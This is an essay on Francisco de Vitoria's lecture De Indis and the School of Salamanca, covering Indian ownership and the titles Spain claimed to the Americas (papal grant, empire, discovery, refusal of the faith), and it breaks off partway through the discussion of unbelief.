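# Vitoria and the Salamanca school on Indian ownership and the right of commerce

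## The conquest and the question put to the theologians

In January 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican friar and the senior professor of theology at the University of Salamanca in Castile, gave a public lecture on Spain's right to rule the peoples of the Americas, now known as *De Indis* ("On the Indians"). Vitoria argued that the Indians, as the Spaniards called those peoples, had owned their lands and governed themselves lawfully before the Spaniards arrived, and that discovering them gave Spain no claim. He also argued that foreigners may travel and trade in any country if they do it no harm, and that a people who refused this without cause could eventually lose their territory in a just war. According to Allemann's *Re-reading Vitoria*, scholars in the 1920s and 1930s made him the founding father of international law, largely because of this lecture and its sequel on war.

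### What Spain held, and on what grounds

Columbus first reached the Caribbean in October 1492. By 1539 Spaniards had conquered Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic), Puerto Rico, Jamaica, Cuba, much of Central America and the Aztec empire in Mexico, which they renamed New Spain. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in Peru in 1532. Bartolomé de las Casas, a settler who became a Dominican and the fiercest critic of the conquest, later arranged *A Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies* (English edition of 1992) by territory, from Hispaniola to Venezuela.

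The Crown of Castile based its claim to these lands chiefly on a gift from the pope. In *Inter caetera*, a papal letter of 4 May 1493, Alexander VI granted Ferdinand and Isabella and their heirs all the islands and mainlands "found and to be found" beyond a north–south line a hundred leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde, with "full and free power, authority, and jurisdiction of every kind". He exempted lands that a Christian ruler already held by Christmas 1492 but not those of non-Christian rulers, although he noted that "very many peoples living in peace" inhabited the islands. In return he ordered the monarchs to send learned men to teach the inhabitants the Catholic faith. He also forbade everyone else, on pain of excommunication, to go there for trade or any other reason without Spanish permission. A year later Spain and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas on a line further west.

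According to *Defending Empire*, a history of the Salamanca theologians' part in the affair, the monarchy treated the papal grant as its principal claim to its American kingdoms until it lost them in the nineteenth century. The grant was also the basis for the Requerimiento, a summons to submit that conquerors read out to Indians before attacking them.

A conqueror hoped to receive an encomienda, a grant of people. An official assigned the Indians of a district to a Spaniard, the encomendero, who could make them work for him and owed them protection and Christian teaching in return. The practice grew out of Columbus's division of the islanders of Hispaniola among his settlers, and colonists carried it to Mexico and Peru. *Encomienda and Hacienda*, a study of the great estates of Spanish America, traces how the Crown later added tribute to the labour and then tried to limit encomenderos to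 tribute alone. An encomienda carried no title to land, but encomenderos regularly acquired land inside their districts by separate grant or purchase.

The Crown distinguished the encomienda from slavery and restricted encomenderos from bequeathing their Indians, trading them or moving them elsewhere (Yeager 1995, *Encomienda or Slavery*). Yeager argues that these restrictions gave colonists an incentive to use up the native workforce faster, presumably because a holder who could neither sell his workers nor count on leaving them to his children had little reason to preserve them. Las Casas held an encomienda in Cuba, his reward for taking part in the island's conquest, until he had a crisis of conscience. *Prophet and apostle*, a study of his career, dates the crisis to 1514, based on his own account.

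Public protest had begun three years earlier. On the fourth Sunday of Advent 1511, Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican on Hispaniola, told a congregation of colonists that they were living and dying in mortal sin. His fellow friars had signed the text beforehand. Las Casas heard the sermon and wrote it down many years later. In his account, *The Cry of Montesinos*, the preacher asks "by what right, and by what justice" the colonists keep the Indians in bondage, and on what authority they have made war on people living peacefully in their own lands. He also asks, "Are these not men?" and "Do they not have rational souls?" Las Casas adds that the listeners were dumbfounded and that none of them changed their ways.

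Montesinos complained of both the Spaniards' cruelty and their lack of right. Kinder masters could have answered the first complaint but not the second, which Vitoria took up.

Seed, in *Are These Not Also Men*, dates four decades of political controversy in Spain from this sermon. The Crown's advisers responded quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *School of Salamanca*, a meeting at Burgos in 1513 declared the royal title sound, and one argument made in that connection was that the Indians were natural slaves, Aristotle's term for people fit only to be ruled by others. In 1537, before Vitoria spoke, Pope Paul III, whom Las Casas had influenced, declared the opposite, that the Indians were fully human and rightful owners of what they possessed.

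### Vitoria and the School of Salamanca

Vitoria (1486–1546) studied in Paris, where he helped to prepare an edition of the *Summa theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work became central to Dominican teaching. In 1526 the university at Salamanca elected him to its Prime Chair of Theology, the most important professorship in the Spanish kingdoms, which he held until his death. Contrary to the statutes, he taught from the *Summa*, which treats law and justice at length. People also brought him practical questions on these subjects, including the Portuguese slave trade, secret marriages, and raising the price of corn after a poor harvest. He pretended to think little of such consultations and wrote that it was foolish for a man like him even to think about public affairs. *Defending Empire* calls this somewhat disingenuous, with good reason, since several Salamanca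 theologians left teaching to serve as diplomats, royal councillors and confessors.

Scholars use the name "School of Salamanca" for different groups. In the narrow sense, it means two or three generations of Vitoria's pupils, above all the Dominicans Melchor Cano and Domingo de Soto, who was also Vitoria's colleague and later confessor to the emperor Charles V. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a broad sense that covers roughly all of Spanish scholastic theology, including the Jesuits Luis de Molina and Francisco Suárez and some writers who were never at Salamanca. *The School of Salamanca* (Duve, Egío and Birr, 2021) widens it further to a network of scholars reaching as far as Mexico and the Philippines. Older histories had tended to treat the scholars there as passive recipients of European learning. Duve also explains that a professor in Castile could know so much about the Indies because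 missionaries came back to their old university and the religious orders sent reports to their monasteries.

Vitoria gave his views on the conquest in a *relectio*, a formal public lecture in which a professor returned to a topic from his ordinary course before the whole university. He delivered fifteen between Christmas 1527 and the spring of 1543, and thirteen survive. He often used them to discuss current affairs. One on marriage followed a letter from the empress Isabella about Henry VIII's separation from Catherine of Aragon, though Vitoria sidestepped the question of divorce. In another, on temperance, he had already criticised the case for intervening in the Americas.

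### How the lecture reached modern readers

None of this appeared in print while Vitoria was alive. His daily lectures survive only as notes that students took from dictation, and editors long supposed the same of the *relectiones*. One of them, Herbert Francis Wright, who prepared the Latin text in *De Indis et de Ivre Belli Relectiones*, doubted that any manuscript still existed, but scholars have since worked from several. Allemann reports that the copies scribes made in Vitoria's lifetime agree almost word for word, and that the fullest, which dates from about 1540 and belongs to the cathedral library of Palencia, contains a reference to its "original". So the surviving text probably goes back to Vitoria's own lost copy, and it is a more reliable record of his wording than classroom notes would be.

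Jacques Boyer, a Salamanca bookseller, published the first edition at Lyon in 1557. It had many errors, some of them important. In one passage Vitoria described an opposing view, that the barbarians had no dominion because they were always in mortal sin. Boyer's printer dropped four Latin words from the passage, leaving a flat statement that the barbarians were not in mortal sin. Alonso Muñoz, a Dominican who had studied under Vitoria, corrected the book against manuscripts for a Salamanca edition of 1565.

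Wright dated the lecture to 1532 because Vitoria says near the beginning that the Indians came under Spanish power forty years earlier. Anthony Pagden and Jeremy Lawrance, in their note to *On the American Indians* (1991), hold that he wrote it for the academic year 1537–8 and delivered it in January 1539, which would make "forty years" a round number. The later date fits the manuscript of the sequel, *On the Law of War*, whose scribe recorded that Vitoria delivered it on 19 June 1539. Charles V also wrote that year to express his displeasure at such discussions.

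There are two English translations. The Carnegie Institution of Washington published John Pawley Bate's in 1917 among its classics of international law, spelling Vitoria's name "Victoria". Pagden and Lawrance's 1991 translation draws on the Palencia manuscript.

### A rule for doubtful acts

In *On the Indians Lately Discovered* (Bate's title), Vitoria took as his text Christ's command to teach and baptise all nations, which raised the question whether Christians may baptise the children of unbelievers against their parents' wishes. He announced three parts but delivered only the first, on the right by which the Indians had come under Spanish rule. The second was to cover the Spanish monarchs' power over the Indians in civil matters, and the third the power of the monarchs or the Church over them in religion.

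Vitoria began with an objection to holding the discussion at all. According to this objection, rulers would never be secure in anything if they had to keep reopening titles that their advisers had settled. It held that Ferdinand, Isabella and Charles V were scrupulous Christians who must have looked into the matter, so raising it again was like "looking for a knot in a bulrush". Vitoria replied with a general account of what people should do when they do not know whether an act is right.

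Some cases need no inquiry, since nobody has to deliberate about whether to commit perjury. In a case of real doubt, as with many commercial contracts, a person must find out before acting. Someone who goes ahead without asking sins, even if the act turns out to be lawful. He cannot plead ignorance, because ignorance excuses only when it is "invincible", meaning that reasonable effort would not have removed it, and he made no effort. The people to ask are the wise, by whom Vitoria chiefly meant the prelates, preachers and confessors whom the Church had appointed to give such advice. From this he drew three propositions:

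1. In a doubtful matter a person must consult those whose business it is to advise, whether or not the act is in fact lawful.
2. If they rule that the act is unlawful, he must follow their ruling, and he has no excuse for going ahead even if they are mistaken.
3. If they rule that it is lawful and he follows them, he is safe in conscience, even if they are mistaken.

Vitoria held that a person must obey a prohibition from the learned even when it is mistaken. His example is a man who doubts whether the woman he lives with is truly his wife. If learned doctors tell him he may not sleep with her and he does so anyway, he sins, even if she really is his wife. Cardinal Cajetan, the leading commentator on Aquinas, had been more lenient. He held that a woman who wears face paint after preachers have condemned it as a mortal sin commits no mortal sin if she does not believe them and the paint is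 in fact harmless. Vitoria called this view dangerous. He argued that just as a judge must decide on what the parties have alleged and proved, whatever he privately thinks, a person judging his own conduct must follow demonstrable reason or the authority of the wise.

Allowing a ruler to rely on mistaken approval has a drawback, because it leaves him blameless for a wrong that his advisers approved. Vitoria held that the ruler is safe only until a person of sufficient authority, or a sufficiently strong argument, gives him reason to doubt.

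Vitoria then applied this to the Indies. Learned and upright men had managed the business, which was a reason to presume it just. But he had also heard of "so many massacres, so many plunderings of otherwise innocent men", and of princes stripped of their rule. The case was therefore doubtful and called for advice. His lecture was such advice, and by his own rule a contrary opinion from the holder of the Prime Chair could end the security the Crown had drawn from earlier opinions. He did not say so outright, and declared that he had no wish to raise new complaints.

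### Why theologians, and the words they used

Vitoria doubted that the right people had been asked to settle the matter. The earlier opinions had come mostly from jurists, the university's experts in Roman and Church law. But the Indians had never been subject to human law, meaning the law that a legislator makes for his own subjects, so no case against them could rest on a Castilian statute. Only law that binds everyone could decide the question: divine law, natural law (the moral rules that human reason can know without revelation) and the law of nations. Jurists did not know enough divine law to decide it by themselves. It was also a question of conscience, which was for priests to judge.

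In his *Introduction* to the later translation, Pagden (1991) notes that theologians of the time regarded their subject as the "mother of sciences", with authority over everything that divine or natural law governed. *Defending Empire* adds that Vitoria was asserting his academic rank and that his arguments are more legal than theological. The lecture supports this, since the first argument Vitoria considers about Indian ownership rests on the Roman law of slavery.

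Most of what follows depends on three terms. *Dominium* means rightful control over things or over people and territory. A farmer has private dominium over his field, and a prince has public dominium over the town he governs. Vitoria asked whether the Indians had both. A *title* is the ground on which someone claims dominium. The buyer of a house holds it by title of purchase, while a burglar who moves in possesses it without title. *Ius gentium*, the law of nations, consists of rules held to be common to all peoples, such as the rule against harming ambassadors. Vitoria derived it from natural law or from the agreement of most of the world, so it could bind people who had never heard of Castile or Rome.

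Vitoria first asked whether the Indians were true owners before the Spaniards came, because if they were not, Spain might have taken what belonged to nobody. He then went through the titles that Spaniards had put forward and rejected seven of them. After that he set out the titles that might be good, starting with the right to travel and trade. He addressed how much force a good title allows partly in *De Indis* and partly in the June lecture, which dealt with the causes of just war and what a victor may take.

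## Who owned the land before the Spaniards came

Vitoria started by presuming that the Indians were owners. When the Spaniards arrived, the Indians had peaceful possession of their goods and ran their own affairs, and Vitoria held that people in that position count as owners until someone shows otherwise. Anyone who wanted to disturb their possession therefore had to give a reason. The presumption covered public as well as private dominium.

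Vitoria set out the case against Indian ownership before answering it. In Roman law a slave owns nothing, because whatever he acquires belongs to his master. According to this argument, the Indians are Aristotle's natural slaves, because they "seem little different from brute animals" and cannot govern themselves. They had no masters, but Roman law let anyone take a slave whose master had abandoned him. If this argument was right, the Indians owned nothing and the Spaniards could take possession of them.

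Pagden (2006), in *Las bases ideológicas de la disputa sobre el dominium*, traces a different argument, used earlier by the Crown's advisers, to the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios. King Ferdinand consulted him after Montesinos's sermon. In Pagden's view, the king mainly wanted to know whether the Crown could profit from the Indians' labour and land, since hardly anyone doubted that it could govern them. Palacios Rubios replied that the islanders had never formed a civil society. Because Roman jurists defined civil society by property relations, he argued, people outside it owned nothing, and their land was open space they happened to inhabit. Pagden thinks this was plausible to Spaniards who knew only the Caribbean, but much less so after the invasions of Mexico and Peru, where they found states that plainly controlled their territory.

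The theologians also objected in principle to the argument that people without a civil society could not own land, because they held that people have natural rights whether or not they live in one. So anyone who denied Indian ownership had to find something about the Indians themselves that disqualified them. Vitoria could think of only four possibilities: that they were sinners, unbelievers, mad or without reason.

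### Sin

Some Christians had taught that dominium depends on grace, God's favour, which a person loses by committing a mortal sin. Vitoria attributed this doctrine to the Waldensians of Lyon, the fourteenth-century English theologian John Wycliffe and Richard FitzRalph, archbishop of Armagh. Its supporters reasoned that all dominium comes from God, who would not give it to sinners, just as a king does not give towns to rebels. God had deposed Saul and expelled Adam from paradise for disobedience. They also argued that God gave human beings dominion over the animals because He had made them in His image, which a sinner no longer displays. Anyone who accepted this doctrine could argue that the Indians had never owned anything, since they had always lived in mortal sin.

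The Council of Constance had condemned Wycliffe's statement that "no one is a civil owner, while he is in mortal sin". That settled the matter for Catholics, but Vitoria also wanted a good argument against the statement. The usual one, from the Paris theologians Pierre d'Ailly and Jacques Almain, did not satisfy him. They imagined a starving man in mortal sin. If he owns nothing because of his sin, any bread he eats belongs to someone else, so he must either let himself die or steal, and both are sins. Vitoria replied that a man in extreme need may take another's bread, and that this man can also escape the dilemma by repenting.

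Vitoria's own argument compared two kinds of dominium. Natural dominium includes a person's control over his own limbs and actions, and is a gift of God. Civil dominium seems to be a creation of human law. If an offence against God destroyed civil dominium, it ought to destroy natural dominium too, since that comes from God more directly. But a sinner still controls his own body and may defend his life, so he keeps his property as well. Vitoria also used his opponents' point about the image of God against them. A human being is God's image by nature, through his power of reasoning, and he does not lose that power by sinning.

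He added other proofs, mostly from Scripture, which gives the title of king to notorious sinners such as Ahab. He also argued that God, who commands people to obey princes and not to take what belongs to others, could hardly have wanted them to be unsure who the princes and owners were. This problem was more pressing in Europe than in America. Pagden argues that Vitoria was really aiming at Luther and Calvin, because subjects who believed that authority depends on grace could depose any king they judged to be without it. He even says that the American case mattered less to Vitoria than the chance to refute them. That may be too strong, given what Vitoria said about the massacres, but Pagden's reading does explain why he took such trouble over a doctrine that the Church had already condemned.

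Vitoria had made the same point in his ordinary course with the example of a prostitute's fee. Although the act was sinful, the client owned the money and gave it willingly, so it is the prostitute's and she does not have to return it. Tellkamp (2009), in *Ius est idem quod dominium*, discusses this example alongside the lecture.

### Unbelief and heresy

The argument from unbelief relied on a papal ruling that heretics forfeit their goods simply by being heretics. Other unbelievers seemed no better off than heretics, so they would own nothing either.

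Vitoria first argued that unbelievers in general could own property. He noted that Saint Paul told Christians to obey princes at a time when every prince was an unbeliever. In the Book of Tobit, Tobias orders the return of a young goat taken from Gentiles because it was stolen. The goat could not have been stolen if Gentiles owned nothing. Vitoria also drew on Aquinas, who argued that ownership rests on natural or human law and that unbelief cancels neither. Taking goods from Muslims or Jews because of their religion was therefore theft or robbery, just as it would be from Christians.

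He then discussed heretics at a length that seems odd in a lecture on the Indies, since the Indians had never held the Catholic faith and could not have deserted it. His main point was that forfeiture is a penalty. No divine law imposes it for heresy. Human law does, and it dates the confiscation back to the day of the offence, but the treasury may not seize anything until a court has condemned the heretic, and until then he remains the owner in conscience. Vitoria worked out what this allows him to do:

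- He may live on his property and give it away.
- He may not sell it if a court could still try him, because the buyer might lose both the goods and the price.
- He may sell it where there is no risk of confiscation, so a Catholic can buy land from a heretic in Lutheran Germany.

Vitoria compared the heretic to a merchant who evades customs duty. The law declares the merchant's goods forfeit at once, but nobody denies that in conscience they are still his. If people who had broken a law that bound them kept their property until a court condemned them, the Indians had an even stronger claim to theirs, because they had never been under that law and no court had tried them.

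### Animals, children and the insane

Vitoria dealt with madness and lack of reason together by asking whether an owner needs reason. Conrad Summenhart, a German theologian who died in 1502, had argued that an owner does not. He reasoned that if ownership is only a right to put something to one's own use, then animals own the plants that God gave them to eat in Genesis, and the stars have a right to shine.

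Vitoria objected that dominium is a right, and that only a being that can be wronged can have rights. Driving a wolf from its prey does not wrong the wolf, and closing a window does not wrong the sun. If animals owned things, taking grass from a stag would be theft. Tellkamp reports that Vitoria also asked, in his classroom commentary, which animal is wronged when a bull and a lion fight, if both have rights. *Dominion Rights* (Mäkinen 2020) explains that *iniuria*, the Latin word for "wrong" here, means moral wrong and not bodily harm, so Vitoria was not denying that animals can be hurt.

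Vitoria also argued that dominium depends on control, since we say something is "in our power" when we can decide what happens to it. Following Aquinas, he held that animals do not choose their own actions, and that a creature without dominium over its own actions cannot have it over other things. The kind of power fire has over water was not enough for dominium, because then a robber would have dominium over any victim he could kill.

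Children were a harder case, because a small child reasons little better than an animal. Vitoria held that children do own things, since they can be wronged and can inherit, and the law does not treat a ward's property as his guardian's. A child also already bears God's image and exists for his own sake, whereas an animal exists for the sake of others. Vitoria thought that "it seems" the permanently insane can have dominium too, because they can suffer wrong, but he left it to the jurists to say whether they could have civil dominium.

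Vitoria left one difficulty unresolved. Neither an animal nor a permanently insane person uses reason, yet he held that only the insane person can be wronged, so something other than the use of reason must make the difference. His remarks about children suggest that it is membership of humankind, the species that God made in His image. Mäkinen similarly takes him to mean that a being can be rational without using its reason. If so, every human being can own things, however limited his abilities, and Vitoria did not need to show that the Indians were intelligent, though he went on to argue that they were.

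### The evidence that the Indians had reason

Vitoria argued that the Indians "have, according to their kind, the use of reason", and cited their institutions as evidence. They had orderly states, with magistrates, overlords and laws. They had settled forms of marriage, workshops and a system of exchange, all of which require reason, and they had a kind of religion. He added that they made no mistakes about things that are obvious to everyone else.

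He supported this by arguing that God and nature do not fail to give a species most of what it needs. Reason is the most distinctive feature of human beings, so it would be strange if a whole people had it and could never use it. Where the Indians did seem stupid, he mostly blamed a "bad and barbarous upbringing" and remarked that many Spanish peasants differed little from animals. This explanation attributed the difference mainly to education, which a people can change.

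Vitoria relied on second-hand evidence. He treated "the Indians" as a single case, though the evidence he listed fits the Aztec and Inca empires much better than the smaller Caribbean communities that Montesinos had defended.

Vitoria still had to answer the argument from Aristotle. According to Vitoria, Aristotle meant that people of weak mind need others to guide them and benefit from it, as children need their parents until they come of age and, in Vitoria's view, as a wife needs her husband. Aristotle did not mean that such people belong to others, or that anyone may seize their inheritance and sell them. Slavery in that sense exists only in civil law, and nobody is born to it. By calling others masters by nature, Aristotle meant that they have a talent for governing, not that they may take power over other people because they are wiser.

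Vitoria's reading of Aristotle is generous. In the opposing argument Aristotle says that it is "just and natural" for such people to be slaves, and Vitoria turns the slave into something like a ward. But this reading gave him a second defence of Indian ownership. Even if the Indians were as inept as their detractors claimed, he said, nobody could deny them dominium or class them with the slaves of civil law. He immediately added that their supposed incapacity might give some right to subject them to Spanish rule, a doubtful title he returned to at the end of the lecture.

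Vitoria concluded that before the Spaniards came the Indians had true dominium in both public and private matters, "just like Christians". The Spaniards therefore could not take property from private persons, or territory from princes, by claiming that the Indians had never been true owners. Christians admitted that Muslims and Jews, whom Vitoria called persistent enemies of Christianity, owned their property, and he thought it harsh to deny the same to the Indians, who had never done Christians any wrong.

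### What Vitoria took from Summenhart and Paris

Vitoria took much of his idea of ownership from Summenhart, though he disagreed with him about animals. Medieval writers used *ius*, "right", in two main ways. For Aquinas it meant the just thing, what is fair between one person and another. Other writers came to use it for a power that belongs to an individual. Mäkinen traces this second use through William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century Franciscan, to the Paris theologian Jean Gerson (1363–1429), who defined a right as a power that belongs to someone "according to the dictate of right reason".

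Summenhart made Gerson's definition systematic in a treatise on contracts published in 1500. According to Tellkamp, Summenhart treated right and dominium as the same thing, though dominium in the strict sense also implies superiority. A son has a right to his father's support, for example, but is not his father's lord. Summenhart had already argued that a man in mortal sin keeps his civil dominium, so Vitoria was not the first to separate ownership from grace.

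Vitoria had learned this way of thinking in Paris. In *Derecho subjetivo, naturaleza y dominio en Francisco de Vitoria*, Cendejas Bueno (2020) lists Almain, the Scottish theologian John Mair and Vitoria's teacher Juan de Celaya among those at the university in his time, and describes Vitoria's theory of rights as a meeting of this tradition with Aquinas's. Vitoria worked it out in the 1530s, while lecturing on Aquinas's account of restitution, the duty to give back what one has wrongly taken. He distinguished three meanings of dominium. It can mean superiority, as a prince has over his subjects, or full legal property as opposed to mere use or possession. In its widest sense it means any power to use a thing in accordance with the law, which is the same as a right.

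The widest sense suited his subject because restitution is owed to more people than full legal owners. Someone who robs a tenant of the use of a field has wronged the tenant, even if someone else owns it. Mäkinen cites the historian Annabel Brett's point that a priest could not absolve a person who had taken what was not his until he returned it. So if the Indians had dominium, a conqueror who kept their goods without a good title could not be forgiven just by confessing.

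A general right to use things does not explain how a family comes to own a particular field. In the same lectures, Tellkamp reports, Vitoria suggested that people had divided up the land without any formal agreement. One man began farming here and another there, and each left the other's land alone. Vitoria called this "virtual" consent and thought it sufficient for the law of nations. By that reasoning, land in an Indian village could have owners without a written deed or statute, although Vitoria did not apply this reasoning to the Indies in this part of *De Indis*.

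Palacios Rubios had made ownership depend on civil society, and Wycliffe on grace. If instead it follows from being rational, nobody has to grant it, and strangers must respect it from the day they arrive, without a treaty, a common ruler or, as Cendejas Bueno notes, any act of promulgation. But basing ownership on reason did not make people equal or free. Mäkinen warns that these were not human rights in the modern sense, and notes that Molina, who also based dominium on reason and free will, still defended slavery as an institution of the law of nations.

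### The pope's declaration of 1537

Pope Paul III had reached a similar conclusion in the bull *Sublimis Deus* two years before the lecture. According to Empire and American Religion's *Sublimis Deus* (2026), a university introduction to the text, priests working in the Spanish colonies had complained to him of unjust wars and enslavement, which colonists excused by calling the Indians subhuman. In the English text at New Advent, a Catholic reference site, Paul protected the liberty and property of the Indians and of any people Christians might later discover, "even though they be outside the faith".

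Vitoria did not cite the bull when he argued that the Indians were owners. Paul stressed that the Indians could understand the Catholic faith and, by his information, were eager to receive it, but Vitoria's argument would stand even if they had no interest in the faith. Vitoria also recognised their princes as true rulers, whereas the surviving protection in the bull covers liberty and possessions. *On the Papal Bull, Sublimis Deus*, an essay on the advocacy site Doctrine of Discovery, argues that Paul never meant to remove Spain's claim to sovereignty, so the most the Indians could hope for was freedom under Spanish rule. The site is critical of the papal grants.

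The bull's legal force is also uncertain. The Spanish government resented it and pressed Paul to revoke it, but Empire and American Religion finds it unclear whether he formally did. In 1538 he annulled the related *Pastorale officium*, and Doctrine of Discovery says this effectively nullified *Sublimis Deus* as well.

### Who judges competence

The weak point of Vitoria's argument is that he relied, as Paul did, on reports about what the Indians were like. His proof that they had reason is a list of institutions that a Spaniard would recognise, such as magistrates, marriage and trade. A people with no magistrates and little trade would do badly on that test. Pagden notes that Britain based most of its claims to land in North America, and later in Australia, on the argument that such peoples had no property, and that Norway was still using this argument against Sami reindeer herders in the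 1980s. Vitoria rejected it, but he also encouraged people to treat European institutions as evidence of reason.

Vitoria had a partial defence, since he held that children own property and that the Indians would be owners even if they were as incapable as their critics said. They could still lose control of their property, though, because a child's guardian manages what the child owns. Pagden finds this consequence in Vitoria's colleague Domingo de Soto, who allowed for a limited dominium to explain how minors can own things they are not yet permitted to manage. Pagden observes that the Indians could be described as being in the same position.

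Vitoria also gave the Indians no part in judging whether they owned the land. His rule for doubtful cases left that to the learned men of the Church, and in 1539 the ones Charles V would consult were Spaniards. The presumption of ownership helped the Indians only until those advisers found sufficient cause to set it aside.

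## Seven claims to the Indies that Vitoria rejected

Even if the Indians owned their lands, they might have had a superior lord, just as a duke who owns his estates is still subject to a king. Owners can also forfeit land or give it away. Vitoria therefore asked what title the Spaniards could have had to take possession of the Indies, and he first considered seven claims that he thought inadequate.

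### The emperor as lord of the world

Charles V was Holy Roman Emperor as well as king in Spain, and some jurists held that the emperor was lord of the whole world. Their chief authority was Bartolus of Sassoferrato, a fourteenth-century commentator on Roman law. They pointed out that in Luke's Gospel Augustus orders a census of "all the world", and that the emperor Antoninus called himself lord of the earth. They also argued that monarchy is the best form of government, so God must have given it to the world, just as He gave the body one heart.

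Vitoria argued that no law had given the emperor this lordship. By natural law people are free, apart from the authority of fathers over children and husbands over wives, and nature gives no reason to prefer a German ruler to a French one. The Bible records no grant of the world to the emperors. Some said that Christ had left the emperor as his deputy in worldly affairs, but Vitoria called this guesswork. He doubted that Christ had been a worldly ruler at all, and pointed out that the empire had split into eastern and western halves and that neither Spain nor France was subject to it. Human law could not have given the emperor the world either, because a legislator can bind only people he already rules. Nor had the emperor acquired it by inheritance, gift, purchase, election or just war.

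Domingo de Soto had attacked the same claim in a lecture of 1534. According to *Defending Empire*, Soto observed that the Romans had never ruled the whole world and that their fame had not even reached the lands across the ocean. He argued that a universal ruler would need the consent of a general assembly of humankind, and that even if one had met in the distant past, the discovery of new peoples would have cancelled its decision.

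Vitoria added that even if the emperor were lord of the world, this would not justify the conquest. Those who called him that meant that he had jurisdiction over the world, not that he owned it. Jurisdiction would not entitle him to depose the Indian princes, set up new ones, tax the provinces or give away towns as he pleased. Castilians had another reason to reject the claim, because it would have made Castile subject to every future emperor, even one who was not its king.

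### The pope's grant

The second claim, and the Crown's main one, was the pope's grant. *Defending Empire* quotes Spain's 1680 law code for the Indies, in which the king still claims them "by donation of the Holy Apostolic See" and other just titles. The legal theory behind the grant went back to the thirteenth-century Church lawyer Hostiensis, who reasoned that Roman law had made the emperors owners of the world and that the popes were their heirs, so a pope could distribute the world as he wished. Nicholas V had already granted Portugal much of the African coast in 1454. Because Alexander VI's grant covered lands still to be found, it reduced their inhabitants to caretakers until the true owner arrived.

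Many outsiders later scoffed at the grant. The English geographer Richard Hakluyt remarked that Alexander, himself a Spaniard, had unsurprisingly favoured Spain. Vitoria's objection concerned the limits of papal power, not Alexander's motives. Couto and Montes d'Oca, in *Francisco de Vitoria*, place him between those who put worldly rulers under the pope and those who separated the two powers completely. Vitoria accepted that the pope had some worldly power, but only as much as his spiritual office required. On this view, the pope could strike down laws that encouraged sin, settle a dispute between Christian princes about to go to war, and sometimes even depose a king.

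Vitoria then used this limit against the grant. He argued that the pope has no spiritual authority over people outside the Church, citing Saint Paul's question, "what have I to do to judge them also that are without?" Since the pope's worldly power exists only to serve his spiritual power, he has no worldly power over the Indians either. Vitoria added that the pope could not give such power away even if he had it, because it would belong to the office, and no pope can leave his successor with less than he received.

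Some lawyers argued that even if the pope could not simply give the Indies away, the Indians had to acknowledge him as their superior, and Christians could make war on them if they refused. Vitoria found it absurd to allow war on the Indians for rejecting Christ's deputy when the same lawyers admitted that nobody could attack them for rejecting Christ. No unbeliever acknowledged the pope's lordship, so the argument amounted to punishing unbelief, which even its supporters would not allow. He concluded that when the Spaniards first sailed to America "they took with them no right to occupy the lands".

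### Discovery

Vitoria said that discovery was the only title anyone claimed at first, and that Columbus had sailed with no other. The argument for it came from the *Institutes*, the textbook of Roman law that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century. By the law of nations, a thing that belongs to nobody becomes the property of the first person to take it, as a fish in the sea belongs to whoever catches it. The same rule gave a deserted region to its first occupants. Supporters of the claim said that the Spaniards owned the Indies because they had been the first to find and occupy them.

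Vitoria accepted the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, but he held that it did not apply to the Indies, which already had owners. He thought this so plain that "not much" needed saying about it.

Vitoria's earlier proof that the Indians had both kinds of dominium mattered here. If they had owned their private fields but had no rulers, a Spaniard might have conceded the fields and claimed the vacant right to rule. If they had had princes but no private property, he might have accepted the princes' rule and claimed the farmland.

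Vitoria added that discovery by itself gave no more support to seizing the Indians "than if it had been they who had discovered us". If a fleet from the Caribbean had reached Seville in 1492, its crew would have found a country that nobody at home had heard of, and by the Spaniards' reasoning they could have claimed Castile. No Spaniard would have accepted this, because Castile already had owners and a queen, and a discoverer's ignorance of a land's owners does not end their ownership.

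A Spaniard could have replied that the two cases differed because his people were Christians, or wiser, and the Indians were not. But he would then be basing his claim on religion or wisdom instead of discovery, and he would have to show that one of these gave a right to land. Vitoria had already denied that unbelief or a lack of learning cancels ownership. The reversal test would not by itself persuade someone who disagreed with him about that, so it depends on his earlier argument about who can be an owner.

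Vitoria conceded that discovery could have some effect when joined to another title. Later in the lecture he argued that, because Spain's monarchs had paid for the voyages and had the good fortune to find the New World, it was just that only Spaniards should enjoy the fruits of the discovery. The pope could forbid other Christians to go there if that helped to spread the Gospel. Vitoria also thought that the discovery justified a royal tax of a fifth or more on the gold and silver that Spaniards brought home. The discovery gave the Crown these claims against other Europeans and its own subjects, and took nothing from the Indians.

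Almost three centuries later, the United States Supreme Court also described discovery as a rule among Europeans. Tyler (1980), in *Concerning the Indians Lately Discovered*, quotes Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Marshall wrote that the European nations, wanting to avoid war with one another, had agreed that discovery gave title to the discovering government against the others. That government then had "the sole right of acquiring the soil from the natives". The Indians could therefore sell to only one buyer, and so lost part of an owner's usual rights under an agreement they had never joined. Tyler notes that relations between the discoverer and the inhabitants were then largely left to the consciences of kings.

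Vitoria accepted the Roman rule that an uninhabited region goes to whoever occupies it first, and he later applied it to gold in the ground and pearls in the sea that nobody had yet appropriated. His dispute with the conquerors was about whether the Indies in fact had owners, so anyone who could show that a particular valley had none could still claim it. He did not say how people must use land before it counts as theirs, so it is unclear whether they would own a forest where they hunt for part of the year. Tyler remarks that the Americas had no blocks of unoccupied territory waiting for European settlers.

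### Refusing the Christian faith

The next claim was that the Indians had heard of Christianity and refused it. Its supporters argued that the refusal was a mortal sin and that princes, as God's ministers, could punish it. They also argued that Christians could go to war to stop pagans from blaspheming against Christ, and that because unbelief was a worse sin than blasphemy, they could go to war over unbelief too.

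Vitoria worked out when a person sins by not believing:

1. Someone who has never heard of Christ does not sin by failing to believe in him, because his ignorance is invincible.
2. Someone who has only been told that Christianity is true, without proof or persuasion, does not sin by declining to believe it.
3. Someone whom preachers ask to listen peacefully, and who refuses even to hear them, sins mortally.
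4. Someone who has heard reasonable arguments, offered patiently and more than once by people who live good lives, must believe or sin mortally.

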